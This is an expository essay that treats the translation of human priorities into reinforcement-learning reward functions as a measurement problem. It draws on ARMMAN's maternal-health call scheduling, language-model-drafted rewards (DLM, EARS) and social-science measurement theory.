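# Turning Human Priorities into Machine Objectives as a Measurement Problem

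## Priorities, reward functions and measurement

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that score well. The score comes from a *reward function*, a formula that assigns a number to each situation or action. People seldom think of their priorities as formulas. They want a health program to "favor the poorest mothers" or an assistant to "be helpful," and someone has to translate those words into a formula. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now often do this. Social scientists face much the same task when they measure poverty or democracy. They have developed ways to check whether a number measures what it is supposed to, and these checks also apply to reward functions.

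### Who gets the call

ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit, sends recorded health advice by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. The service, mMitra, began in 2013. According to ARMMAN's *mMITRA*, it tries each message up to nine times, in a language and time slot the woman has chosen. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90% of enrolled women live below the World Bank's international poverty line and that roughly 22% drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can bring some of them back, but the mothers far outnumber the staff. Since April 2022, a system named SAHELI has drawn up the weekly call list, and more than 350,000 mothers have benefited.

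SAHELI treats the problem as a *restless multi-armed bandit*. Each mother is an "arm" and is either engaged or not engaged in a given week. Her state can change whether or not anybody phones her (hence "restless"), but a call affects the probabilities. Staff can make only K calls a week, so the system tries to choose the K mothers for whom a call will add most to engagement over the long run.

Finding the exact best answer is infeasible for large populations, so SAHELI uses a shortcut called the Whittle index. Each mother's index is the size of the bonus for *not* calling her that would make calling and not calling equally attractive. SAHELI selects the K mothers with the highest indices for calls. A rule like this for choosing actions is called a *policy*.

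The policy's reward function is very simple. A mother's state s is 1 if she listened to at least one message that week for more than 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise, and her reward is R(s) = s. The policy is designed to maximize the total reward over all mothers and future weeks, with later weeks counting for less. Verma and colleagues describe a seven-week trial with 23,003 women in which the bandit policy cut the cumulative loss of engagement by 32% compared with making no calls. A simpler round-robin schedule cut it by 5%, which was not statistically significant.

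Now suppose a health worker asks for the calls to favor the poorest. Nothing in R(s) = s answers to that request. Income does already play a part in SAHELI, but only as one of the facts from which the system predicts how a mother will respond to a call. It gives no reason to prefer her. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, studied requests like this in a simulation built on ARMMAN data, where a language model drafted the reward functions. One request was to "slightly weight" the lowest income groups, "the absolute lowest earners in the population." The formula that the experimenters treated as the correct reading, the *reference reward*, was

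$$R = 0.1\,s + 2\,s\,p$$

where p is 1 if the mother's income falls in one of the three lowest brackets (none, up to 5,000, or 5,001 to 10,000) and 0 if it does not. The formula has two *reward terms*, s and s × p, and each has a *weight*, 0.1 and 2, that fixes how much it counts. An engaged mother in the low brackets yields 2.1, any other engaged mother 0.1. That is a ratio of 21 to 1, for a request that asked for a slight preference.

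An invented example shows how the weights can change who gets a call. Two mothers are not currently listening. A call would raise the first mother's chance of listening next week from 30% to 60%, and the second's, who is in the lowest brackets, from 30% to 35%. If only next week counts, the first call is worth 0.30 under the original reward and the second 0.05, so the first mother gets the call. Under the new reward, the first call is worth 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03 and the second 2.1 × 0.05 = 0.105, so the second mother gets it, even though it probably won't change whether she listens.

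The reward, however, depends on whether a mother listens, not on whether she gets a call. A call changes little for a very poor mother who would listen anyway, so the policy tends to pass her over, whatever her weight. Other rules are outside the reward function. In a later trial, reported in *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), no woman could get a second call, and only women who had answered a message in the previous four weeks could get a first. A mother whose phone had been off for a month was therefore ineligible at any weight. The health worker's sentence could mean more calls for the poorest mothers or more listening among them, and the formula uses the second meaning without making that choice explicit.

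### Six terms from measurement

A *construct* is an idea that nobody can observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) uses socioeconomic status as a recurring example. People have a rough sense of what it is, but no instrument can measure it the way a tape measure measures height.

An *operationalization* is the observable procedure or formula that represents the construct. For example, researchers often measure a young child's language ability by asking parents to mark the words the child says or understands on a long checklist. The textbook chapter *Measurement* presents this checklist as a trusted procedure because its scores agree closely with those from transcripts of children's speech.

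A *proxy* is an observable variable used in place of an unobserved one, such as income for socioeconomic status. Income reflects status well for a chief executive or a barista, but not for an artist with a small income and a large inheritance. The ARMMAN reward relies on two proxies. Thirty seconds of listening to a message stands for engagement, and engagement stands for the health of mothers and babies, which is ARMMAN's ultimate concern. Thirty seconds is half of an average message according to Verma and colleagues, and about a quarter according to Behari and colleagues.

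Dasgupta and colleagues tested the second step. They enrolled 34,453 women, had the system schedule calls for half of them, and later surveyed some of those who had taken a call alongside comparable women from the other half. In the first two of three enrollment groups, 31% of the women who had taken a call were still taking calcium after delivery, compared with 24% of the others. They also did better on a question about the baby's birth weight. A gain in iron supplements was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence is encouraging but thin. Only two of 22 comparisons were significant, when chance alone would produce about one, and the third group showed no significant difference. The study also compared women who had answered the health worker's call with women nobody had tried to call. People who answer may differ from people who don't, even after the researchers'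 matching.

*Measurement error* is the difference between the value a procedure records and the true value. If a ruler is held at a slightly different angle each time, the error is random, and the average of many readings approaches the true value. Jacobs and Wallach cite research in which both men and women overstated their height on dating websites, men more often and by more. This error is systematic, so averaging does not remove it.

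*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Five readings of one person's height between 171 and 173 cm agree well. A New York teacher whose effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year, another of Jacobs and Wallach's cases, had reason to doubt the score. *Measurement* gives the formula

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of the true values}}{\text{variance of the observed values}}$$

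which has an awkward consequence for ARMMAN. The observed variance includes the error, so if the true values lie close together, the same amount of error swamps more of the difference between people. An income question that separates rich from poor across a whole country may be much worse at picking out the poorest in a group where nine in ten are below the poverty line already.

*Validity* is how well a measure captures the construct it is meant to capture, in a given use. A bathroom scale can give the same reading ten times in a row and still be a bad measure of fitness. Jacobs and Wallach argue that validity is a matter of degree and distinguish seven kinds of evidence for it, from whether the results look plausible to what happens when people act on them.

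### Four levels, and the one that goes missing

The terms so far separate an idea from its measure. In *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) add a stage between the two. Their scheme has four levels. The *background concept* is the full range of meanings people attach to a term. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, tied to things that can be observed. The *measurement instrument* is the procedure that produces numbers, and the *measurements* are those numbers. Their worked example is text that demeans social groups, but the scheme also applies to rewards, as follows.

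| Level | Demeaning text | Calls to mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Every sense in which text might demean any group | The priority in words: "favor the poorest mothers" |
| Systematized concept | Occurrences of listed patterns, such as likening people to animals, for a chosen set of groups | The defined priority, for instance: "listening by mothers with a household income of 10,000 rupees a month or less counts for more than listening by others" |
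| Measurement instrument | Guidelines for human annotators, and a rule for adding up their counts | The reward function: 0.1s + 2sp |
| Measurements | A number for each piece of text | The individual rewards: 2.1, 0.1 or 0 for each mother each week |

Moving from the first level to the second requires deciding what the concept means, and moving from the second to the third requires deciding how to measure it. Wallach and colleagues want to keep these decisions separate, partly because different people are competent to argue about each. A health worker can object that a household of nine on 10,000 rupees is poorer than a couple on 8,000, but she is much less likely to notice that problem by reading code. Sometimes the available data also affect the definition. If ARMMAN records income only in brackets, it has to either change a definition that requires exact income per head or ask a new question.

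They argue that machine learning researchers tend to skip the second level. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), the paper's earlier version, says that researchers and practitioners "appear to jump straight from background concepts to measurement instruments." Their main examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models. Both define stereotypes broadly and leave crowdworkers to decide whether, say, a factually true generalization about a group counts.

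A survey of the field gives the complaint some support. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles that present benchmarks, the standard tests for language models. According to the summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition or none, and a little under half had no argument or evidence that they measured what they claimed to. The first figure somewhat overstates the problem that Wallach and colleagues describe, because designers who state a definition, even a contested one, have done part of the job.

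Rewards are open to the same complaint as tests of AI systems. Behari and colleagues' second request about poverty is for a slight focus on the bottom 12.5% of the income distribution. Its reference reward favors the bracket from 0 to 5,000 and leaves out women with no income, whom the "absolute lowest earners" formula includes. Without a written definition between the request and the code, a reader can't tell whether the omission was a mistake or a choice. The list of brackets that the language model received also doesn't specify the currency, the period, or whether the income is the woman's or her household's.

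### From psychology to machine learning

Psychologists had this argument first. In 1860, Gustav Fechner claimed that sensation could be measured using the smallest change in a light or a sound that a person can notice. Many physicists disagreed, and a British committee that took up the question in 1932 ended in deadlock. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose work on loudness was the committee's main target, answered in 1946 with a much looser standard, under which assigning numbers by a rule counts as measurement. Taken to the extreme, his view lets a researcher define intelligence as whatever IQ tests measure. *Measurement* takes the opposite view, that the construct exists apart from any one test, so a test can get it wrong. Anyone who wants to criticize a reward function needs this second view, because a formula that defines a priority can't misstate it.

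Political scientists often work with disputed ideas such as democracy, and two of them, Robert Adcock and David Collier, set out the four levels in 2001 as a standard that quantitative and qualitative researchers could share. Jacobs and Wallach then applied measurement theory to the study of algorithms. They argued that many of the harms people blame on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization, and that disagreements over rival formulas for fairness are mostly about what fairness means.

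A survey measure describes people, while a reward also directs what a system does. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since institutions act on descriptions. Jacobs and Wallach recount how Britain's Universal Credit system could count two monthly paychecks as one month's income and reduce the claimant's benefit. Unlike that benefit formula, a learning system tries out policies and keeps those that raise its measured reward, including any that raise it through an error in the reward formula. This is one route to what economists call Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once it becomes a target. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes the true reward r\*, which expresses what the designer wants and is too complex to write down exactly, from r̂, the approximation that the system optimizes instead. If a survey records a mother's income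 wrongly, a percentage in a table changes slightly, but the same mistake in r̂ can change which woman the health worker phones.

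## How language models turn a sentence into a reward function

Behari and colleagues wrote the formula 0.1s + 2sp by hand as an answer key and did not give it to the language model. The model had to produce its own formula from the sentence about the "absolute lowest earners." Their system, the Decision-Language Model (DLM), takes one sentence from a person and automatically produces a policy for allocating calls and a *drafted objective*, which is a reward function that a language model writes from a description in words.

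### Inside the loop

The language model in these experiments was Google's Gemini Pro. Its prompt opens with the priority, for example "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution." It then lists yes-or-no facts about each mother: her age bracket, languages, schooling, income bracket, preferred time for calls, who owns the phone, and where she registered. The full record has 43 entries, but the researchers left seven sensitive ones out of the prompts. After the list, the prompt gives rules for the code (one line of Python, always positive, higher when the mother is listening) and a worked example.

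The example translates a request to favor mothers who are both older and richer into the reward 0.1s + 2s × (oldest and richest). All 16 reference rewards in the study have this form and these weights, so a model could match the reference exactly by copying the example and swapping in the right brackets, without working out how much preference "slightly" implies.

From this prompt the model drafts two candidate functions. For each one, the system trains a policy in a simulation of 48 mothers, using response probabilities that the researchers estimated from ARMMAN's records. It then runs the policy and works out who did the listening. The share of a group g is

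$$P(g) = \frac{\sum_{i \in g} S_i}{\sum_{i} S_i}$$

where S_i is the number of simulated steps in which mother i was engaged. The language model receives these shares as text, next to the original sentence, and picks the candidate that fits the sentence better. The winning formula goes into the next prompt as an example of a good previous attempt, and the model drafts again. Behari and colleagues call this step reflection and allow two rounds of it.

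In one run for the sentence about the oldest mothers, one candidate formula favored everyone over 30 and the other everyone over 40. Women aged 51 to 60 accounted for 28.17% of the listening under the first and 31.65% under the second, and the model chose the second. That choice seems right, but the summary is weak evidence for it. A group's share depends on how many mothers belong to it and how readily they listen anyway, and the summary given to the model includes neither figure. It also omits the group's share under ARMMAN's existing reward. It therefore shows which candidate did more for the oldest mothers, but not whether either favored them more than "slightly". The data are also odd, because women over 50 account for more than a quarter of the listening in a program for pregnant women and new mothers, but for none of it in two other summaries in the paper's appendix.

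Choosing a reward early in training is also risky, because the ranking of candidates can change as the policy improves. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by copying a simulated robot arm's policy partway through training, training each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, and scoring all the copies on the same measure of success. While the arm was still clumsy, the ranking was unstable or favored a reward that helped only at the start. Starting on that easier reward and switching later raised the final success rate from about 2% to 16%, so a candidate's value depended partly on when the arm trained on it. This may be less of a problem for the DLM, because deciding whom to phone is much simpler than moving a robot arm. But its policies get only 500 steps of practice per mother before the model compares them.

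### One request, five formulas

The sentence about the oldest mothers appears several times in Behari and colleagues' paper, with different drafts of the reward function. The table shows four of these drafts beside the reference reward. A bracketed age range equals 1 if the mother's age falls in it and 0 otherwise.

| Source | Formula | Engaged mother in the favored group, compared with any other |
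|---|---|---|
| Reference reward | 0.1s + 2s × [51–60] | 21 to 1 |
| First draft | 0.6s + 0.4s × [51–60] | 1.7 to 1 |
| Draft after reflection | s + 0.2s × [51–60] | 1.2 to 1 |
| Losing candidate in the run above | 3s + 4s × [31–60] | 2.3 to 1 |
| Winning candidate in the run above | 0.1s + 2s × [41–60] | 21 to 1 |

Behari and colleagues present the second and third rows as a case where the model found the right feature at once and then used reflection to refine the weights. The feature is right, but the ratio of the weights fell from 1.7 to 1.2, further from the reference ratio of 21. A reader who takes "slightly" literally might well prefer 1.2 to every other ratio in the table, including the reference.

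This pair also bears on Behari and colleagues' theory of why the loop should work. They assume the correct reward is a weighted sum of a few features, R(s, z) = wᵀφ(s, z), where φ lists the candidate features for a mother with characteristics z and w holds their weights. The model first picks the relevant features from general knowledge. It then tries weights from a coarse grid, such as 0.1, 1 and 10, and keeps those that improve the summary. With m relevant features and 2K possible weights for each, there are (2K)^m combinations, but tuning one weight at a time takes only on the order of mK trials. Behari and colleagues prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can carry out this search.

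The proof shows that some transformer could do it, but doesn't establish whether Gemini Pro does. It also assumes that the model's judgment is *monotone*, meaning that the model never rates a candidate worse when every weight moves closer to its correct value. In the second and third rows of the table, both weights moved further from the reference, so a model with monotone judgment that compared the two drafts directly would not have ranked the refined draft above the first.

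### How close the drafts came

The 16 test sentences covered age, income, schooling, language, phone ownership and call times. Behari and colleagues tested them on data from 7,668 mothers, whose listening ARMMAN had followed for seven weeks in 2022. Everything took place in simulation and in English, and no mother received a call because of a drafted objective. For each sentence they repeated the training 200 times and computed the *mean normalized reward*:

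$$\text{MNR} = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{reference}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

All three quantities on the right are totals under the reference reward. R is the total for the policy being tested, R_random is the total for calling mothers at random, and R_reference is the total for a policy trained on the reference reward. A score of 0 therefore means the tested policy does no better than random calling, and a score of 1 means it does as well as the policy trained on the reference reward.

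ARMMAN's existing reward, which does not depend on the sentence, averaged 0.57. First drafts averaged 0.87 and refined drafts 0.93. An appendix table gives 0.85 and 0.92 for the drafts, and its 16 rows average to those figures. The main text may use a different kind of average, since the paper mentions one that drops the most extreme runs. The differences between the two sets of figures are too small to affect the conclusion.

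The 0.57 is more important because it is the score for a policy that ignores the request. Such a policy still gets more than halfway to the top score, since every reference reward gives some credit for any mother who listens. First drafts closed about 70% of the gap between 0.57 and the top score, and refined drafts closed about 84%. That is a good result for a system whose only human input was a sentence, though the worked example in the prompt must have helped.

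Results also vary a good deal around the averages. The last column below gives *precision*, the share of features in a first draft that also appear in the reference reward.

| Who the sentence favors | Existing reward | First draft | Refined draft | Precision, first draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 12.5% by income | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| Absolute lowest earners | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
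| The oldest | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| The youngest and the oldest | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Hindi speakers | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Mothers with little education | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |

Refinement significantly improved the score for eight of the 16 sentences. It lowered the score for four, and the drop was significant for two of these, including the sentence about the youngest and the oldest. Behari and colleagues suggest that the loop sometimes keeps revising a formula that was already good enough. They also tried asking the model to reason step by step before answering, but this brought no significant improvement overall. For the bottom 12.5% by income, the refined score was 0.62 with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 0.97 without it.

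They are more positive about the model's choice of features than their table justifies. They write that drafted rewards have "consistently high precision and recall." (*Recall* is the share of the reference's features that the draft includes.) Across the 16 sentences, the precision of first drafts ranges from 0.04 to 0.97 and is below 0.5 for eight of them. Recall ranges from 0.11 to 1.00 over the first eight sentences alone. Reflection raises most of these figures, usually by a few hundredths.

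The model did best when the sentence nearly named an entry in the list. "Speak Hindi" corresponds to one entry, as do the call times and registration with an NGO, and precision on these was 0.87 or better. The model did much worse when it had to infer which entries the words referred to, and worst on a sentence with deliberately loose wording about "technical challenges." The two requests about poverty differed in the same way. "Lowest income_bracket groups" contains the variable's name and a plain direction. "The bottom 12.5%" is numerically more exact, but the prompt doesn't include how many mothers fall in each bracket, so the model had to guess the cutoff, and about three in four of the features it used were not in the reference. Those drafts still scored 0.97 after refinement, perhaps because a formula with a few extra income brackets leads to many of the same calls.

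### Robots first

Most earlier work on drafted rewards comes from robotics and games. *LocusRL* (2026) places a 2023 paper by Kwon and colleagues in a line of research where language models supply goals, rewards or preferences themselves. In Text2Reward and Eureka, the model instead writes the reward as a program. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) says that Text2Reward turns a stated goal into Python code with a person in the loop, while Eureka generates many versions and improves them by evolutionary search. On 29 simulated robot tasks, Eureka's rewards beat those of human specialists 83% of the time. But Eureka could check its candidates against a numerical score of success, such as whether the robot had done the task. Behari and colleagues point out that their setting has no such score. Having a trustworthy number for "the poorest mothers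 are better served" would already solve most of the measurement problem.

### The case for leaving it to language

In *The End of Reward Engineering*, a position paper about teams of cooperating machines, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that writing reward functions by hand is becoming obsolete. Eureka's results are a main part of their evidence. They argue that a formula made of weighted terms loses much of what people mean by "collaborate efficiently," whereas "language directly captures concepts." They add that a language model can use its general knowledge to include considerations an engineer would forget, and that outsiders can inspect a sentence more easily than a row of weights.

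Su and colleagues propose five experiments to test these claims but report no results from them. They concede that "agents should cooperate" has several readings and that the same sentence may produce quite different rewards. If words carry the concept, as they argue, a fuller description should lead to a better formula, and other researchers have since tested this prediction.

### Adding detail to the description

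*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses Gemini 3 and three simulators. Depending on the simulator, a policy tightens or relaxes lockdown rules during an epidemic, doses insulin for a patient with diabetes, or drives a group of autonomous cars among ordinary highway traffic. Each simulator has two reference rewards from earlier research, so there are six targets.

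The simplest method was direct prompting, where the model writes the whole reward function in one go. In every condition, the model received the task and a description of what the simulator records. One condition added nothing else, and another added a "realistic" description, meant to resemble what a careful stakeholder could write. The last used a "privileged" description, which a separate model had written after reading the code of the reference reward. The privileged descriptions are very detailed. One for the epidemic lists every term and gives exact trade-offs, such as one more percentage point of the population in critical condition weighing as much as the strictest lockdown.

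Their own method, Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), has two stages. It starts with a scripted conversation between two copies of the model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They list what people might care about, discard whatever the simulator's data can't measure, and write a short Python function for each remaining item. For the epidemic, these features might be the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the rules, and hospital capacity. The stakeholder also estimates the lowest and highest total each feature could plausibly reach over a run. This conversation partly substitutes for the missing second level in Wallach and colleagues' scheme, because it produces a list of concerns that a person could read and dispute before any weights exist. In the second stage, EARS learns the weights from judgments about which of two imagined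 outcomes is better.

To score a drafted reward, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used it to rank 500 *trajectories*. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, such as one simulated epidemic. They then compared that ranking with the one from the reference reward. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones about 0, and reversed ones −1. Each score for five of the targets is an average of three runs:

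| Reference reward | Direct, realistic | Direct, privileged | EARS, realistic | EARS, privileged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, three terms | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, health risk | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, cost | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed with spacing and smoothness | 0.27 | 0.17 | about 0 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, average speed | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

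The sixth target, an epidemic reward with a fourth term, was among the hardest. Direct prompting scored at most 0.37 on it with any description, and EARS at most 0.43.

A description helped a great deal when the reference reward was simple. For the cost of insulin treatment, direct prompting scored at most 0.20 without a description and 0.84 with the privileged one. When the target was average speed, the privileged description led to a perfect ranking. But for three of the six targets, direct prompting scored 0.21 or below even with the privileged description. For insulin and health risk, that description raised the score by only 0.05 compared with no description, far less than the error in either score. The privileged descriptions also had no consistent advantage over the realistic ones, which contain no exchange rates.

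### Why the detail didn't help

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't test an explanation, but the formulas and descriptions they published suggest one. The fourth term in the harder epidemic reward is a political penalty for tightening the rules when few people are ill:

$$10\left(\frac{\min(\rho - 0.005,\ 0)}{0.005}\right)^2$$

Here ρ is the share of the population that is infected, critically ill or dead, and the penalty applies only when the rules become one level stricter. If ρ is zero, the penalty for a single tightening is 10, the same as for 100 steps of the strictest lockdown. The privileged description gives the correct weight for this term but describes the condition only as a "negligible or very low" infection rate. It omits the 0.5% cutoff and the squared curve.

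Because the weight is so large, those details matter. Suppose 0.4% of the population is infected. The penalty for tightening is then 0.4 under the reference reward. It would be 3.6 in a draft with the same curve but a cutoff of 1%, and 10 in a draft that applies the full penalty anywhere below 0.5%. Each is a fair reading of the description. The three-term epidemic reward is the same formula without the political penalty, and direct prompting scored much higher on it, at 0.68 and 0.58. This fits the explanation, though the two sets of trajectories also differ.

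The health-risk reward for insulin has a similar gap. At each step its penalty is

$$10\left[3.5506\left((\ln b)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\right)\right]^2 + 10u$$

where b is blood glucose in milligrams per deciliter and u is the insulin dose. The glucose part is lowest at about 139. It costs about 25 at a reading of 70 and only about 8 at 208, the same distance on the other side. The privileged description mentions "a non-linear transformation" and says nothing of its shape or its lowest point.

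It also specifies "a very large negative penalty" if the patient dies, but gives no figure. The reference uses ten trillion. A drafter might consider 10,000 very large, but a simulated patient whose glucose stays at 200 for all 5,760 steps accumulates a penalty of about 39,000, so that draft would rank dying early above surviving with high blood sugar. A description can therefore be accurate in every statement and still not determine how outcomes should rank. It is unknown whether any of Gemini 3's drafts made this mistake.

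Missing details can't be the whole explanation, because EARS worked from the same descriptions and scored 0.84 and 0.85 on the insulin health-risk reward, compared with 0.21 and 0.27 for direct prompting. The descriptions and the model's existing knowledge of diabetes were therefore enough to produce a much better formula. EARS probably does better partly because the model compares whole outcomes. A model is unlikely to choose wrongly between a patient who dies and one with high blood sugar, but a model writing code has to pick a number for death and may never check what that number implies over thousands of steps.

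Another experiment helps separate the effect of the features from that of the weights. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the reference reward, instead of a language model, to judge the pairs of imagined outcomes. With features from the two-model conversation, EARS scored 0.73 on the four-term epidemic reward and between 0.71 and 0.94 on the other epidemic and insulin targets. When they instead used the simulator's raw variables as features, no score on these four targets exceeded 0.44. The conversation evidently produced useful features, and much of the remaining difficulty with the four-term reward came from judging trade-offs from a description. The scores with reference judgments may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers fitted their stand-in judge on the same 500 trajectories they later used for scoring.

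The comparison also slightly disadvantages direct prompting. Systems like Eureka and the DLM normally test a draft and revise it, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed that step because they wanted methods that never use the simulator. EARS also needs far more queries to the language model. No stakeholder wrote any of the descriptions. A language model produced even the realistic ones from a summary of the reference reward, so they may be more complete than what a busy health official would supply.

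### What is left of the optimistic case

Su and colleagues are right that general knowledge helps a lot. In the epidemic and insulin simulators, the features that Gemini 3 designed worked far better than the raw variables. Su and colleagues could add that people also lose meaning when they translate by hand, as the answer key's reading of "slightly" suggests. Some of the apparent errors in the drafts may be errors in the answer key.

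Their stronger claim, that language lets people bypass the translation, doesn't hold for the systems tested here. The policy trains on a formula, not on the sentence, and the formula needs a cutoff for "very low" and a number for "very large" even if nobody supplied them. A stronger model than Gemini 3 may guess these values better, so the scores above are not an upper limit. *RDA* (2026) describes a test without a reference reward, using a newer drafting model, apparently GPT-5. An older model, GPT-4.1, watches videos of the trained policy and grades how well the policy's behavior matches the instruction. This avoids treating one hand-written formula as the truth, but the grade depends on how GPT-4.1 interprets the instruction.

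This also makes the argument about inspection look weaker. A sentence is easier to read than code, but a health worker who approved "slightly focus on the oldest" would have approved all five formulas in the earlier table, from 1.2 to 1 up to 21 to 1.

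## Settling what the priority means

People can avoid approving five formulas at once by agreeing on a *defined priority* before anyone writes code. A defined priority states explicitly what the priority includes, excludes and compares. To write one, people find out why the priority matters, then decide the details that the reason leaves open.

### Asking why

Ralph Keeney, a specialist in decision analysis, thinks people usually start in the wrong place. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he gives the example of air pollution standards. The people who develop them tend to focus on parts per million of various pollutants. The people affected, if asked what they cared about, would mention health, visibility and jobs.

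Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, make Keeney's idea the first step in writing a reward. The designer lists every objective of the task, asks why each one is important, adds the answers to the list, and repeats this until no answer leads to anything more basic. A route planner might start with "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction," but both matter only because they save time, so "minimize time" replaces them. "Drive safely" and "drive smoothly" become "minimize collisions" and "minimize passenger discomfort." The aims left at the end are called *fundamental objectives*, while aims that matter only because they serve other aims are called *means objectives*.

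Suppose a manager at ARMMAN asks for calls to favor the poorest mothers, and a colleague asks why. The manager might answer that the poorest are the most likely to drop out. In that case poverty matters only as a sign of that risk, and the system could target the risk directly, in rich and poor alike. Or the manager might say that the poorest have few other sources of medical advice, in which case a poor woman who lives beside a good clinic may not need priority. Or the manager might say that ARMMAN exists to serve the poor and owes them the first claim on its staff, which makes poverty itself the reason. The same request could therefore require three different rewards, depending on the manager's reason for it.

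The distinction also helps prevent counting one concern twice. An article on pipelines in the Journal of Petroleum Technology warns against scoring "fewer accidents" alongside the lives and environmental damage that make accidents matter. Similarly, a reward with separate bonuses for low income and dropout risk would double-count dropout risk if income mattered only because it predicts dropping out.

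It is less clear when to stop. Shi and Knox say to continue until the fundamental objectives "satisfactorily cover" the task, which leaves the decision to judgment. A summary of Keeney's 1992 book, *Value-Focused Thinking*, gives the more useful advice that objectives should match the actions available, because an end in one decision is a means in another. "Healthy families" is the reason for everything ARMMAN does, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two mothers. "More listening among the poorest" helps with that choice, and a phone call can affect it.

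It also helps to ask several people. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, cite research in which people making important personal decisions often failed to name up to half of the objectives they later recognized as important. A single sentence written by one official probably leaves out at least as much.

### The details to fix

Suppose the manager gives the third answer. The table shows what the sentence still leaves open, with one possible set of answers.

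| Detail | What "favor the poorest mothers" leaves open | One possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Does the rule cover everyone enrolled, or only women who can get a call this week? | Everyone enrolled on the first of the month |
| Comparison group | Poor compared with whom? | Other enrolled women |
| Threshold | Where does "poorest" end? | Add whole income brackets from the bottom until they hold at least an eighth of the women |
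| Strength | How much more does listening by these women count? | Two weeks of listening by a woman in the group count as much as three by anyone else |
| Exceptions | What about women with no recorded income, or women who ask for a call? | Staff ask again about income, and anyone who asks for a call gets one |

The comparison group matters because about nine in ten ARMMAN mothers are below the World Bank's poverty line, so a rule that used that line would favor nearly all of them and have little effect. The last exception reflects existing practice. According to Behari and colleagues, any enrolled woman can request a call by leaving a free missed call. Choosing a number for the strength of the priority is harder, but even a rough figure is easier to dispute than "slightly".

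Political scientists call this stage systematizing a concept. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) describe three traps in it. The first is to conclude that any definition will do because there is a choice. Common usage limits the options, and a definition of "poorest" that left out women with no money would need a very good explanation. The second is to insist that one's own definition is the only correct one. Scholars have argued this way about whether democracy is a matter of degree or a yes-or-no condition, with each side appealing to what democracy really means. Adcock and Collier recommend arguing from the purpose of the measure instead, which the answers to "why" supply. The third is to stop at a one-sentence definition. A fuller definition of poverty would specify whether debts, savings and dependents count, and how being poor differs from having little schooling or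 living far from a clinic.

### An eighth of what?

Behari and colleagues' test sentence about the "bottom 12.5% of the income_bracket distribution" is ambiguous despite its exact figure. 12.5% is one eighth, and the list of facts about each mother has eight income brackets, from no income to more than 30,000, so the phrase could mean the poorest eighth of the women or the lowest of the eight brackets. The reference reward fits neither reading, because it uses only the 0 to 5,000 bracket, which is second from the bottom.

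The next table shows how many qualify in an invented population of 1,000 women. Its last column shows the reference reward for the other low-income sentence, the one about the "absolute lowest earners."

| Income bracket | All women | Poorest eighth of women | Lowest of eight brackets | Reference, "bottom 12.5%" | Reference, "absolute lowest earners" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
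| 0–5,000 | 110 | 65 | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| 5,001–10,000 | 480 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 480 |
| 10,001–25,000 (three brackets) | 330 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over 25,000 (two brackets) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **125** | **60** | **110** | **650** |

No woman counts under both the reference reward and the lowest-bracket reading. If the priority means the poorest eighth, the reference leaves out 60 of the 125 women who should qualify and includes 45 who shouldn't. It rewards listening by a woman with no income no more than listening by a woman in the top bracket. The sentence about the "absolute lowest earners" covers almost two thirds of the population, although it sounds like the narrower of the two.

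These data are too coarse to apply the poorest-eighth reading exactly. It would include 65 of the 110 women in the second bracket, but the brackets don't show which of them are poorest. The rule in the earlier table takes whole brackets instead, which gives 60 + 110 = 170 women, or 17%. ARMMAN could also ask women for their exact income, or choose the 65 by lot.

There are two possible defenses of the reference. If the "income distribution" covers only women who have an income, 0 to 5,000 is its lowest bracket, but that leaves seven brackets, and one of seven is 14.3%. "No income" may also mean something other than poverty. If the question was about the woman's own earnings, the bracket could include housewives in comfortable homes. The "no income" bracket is coded −1 in the data, which many datasets use for a missing answer, so some of these women may not have replied. A definition would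 have to settle this under exceptions.

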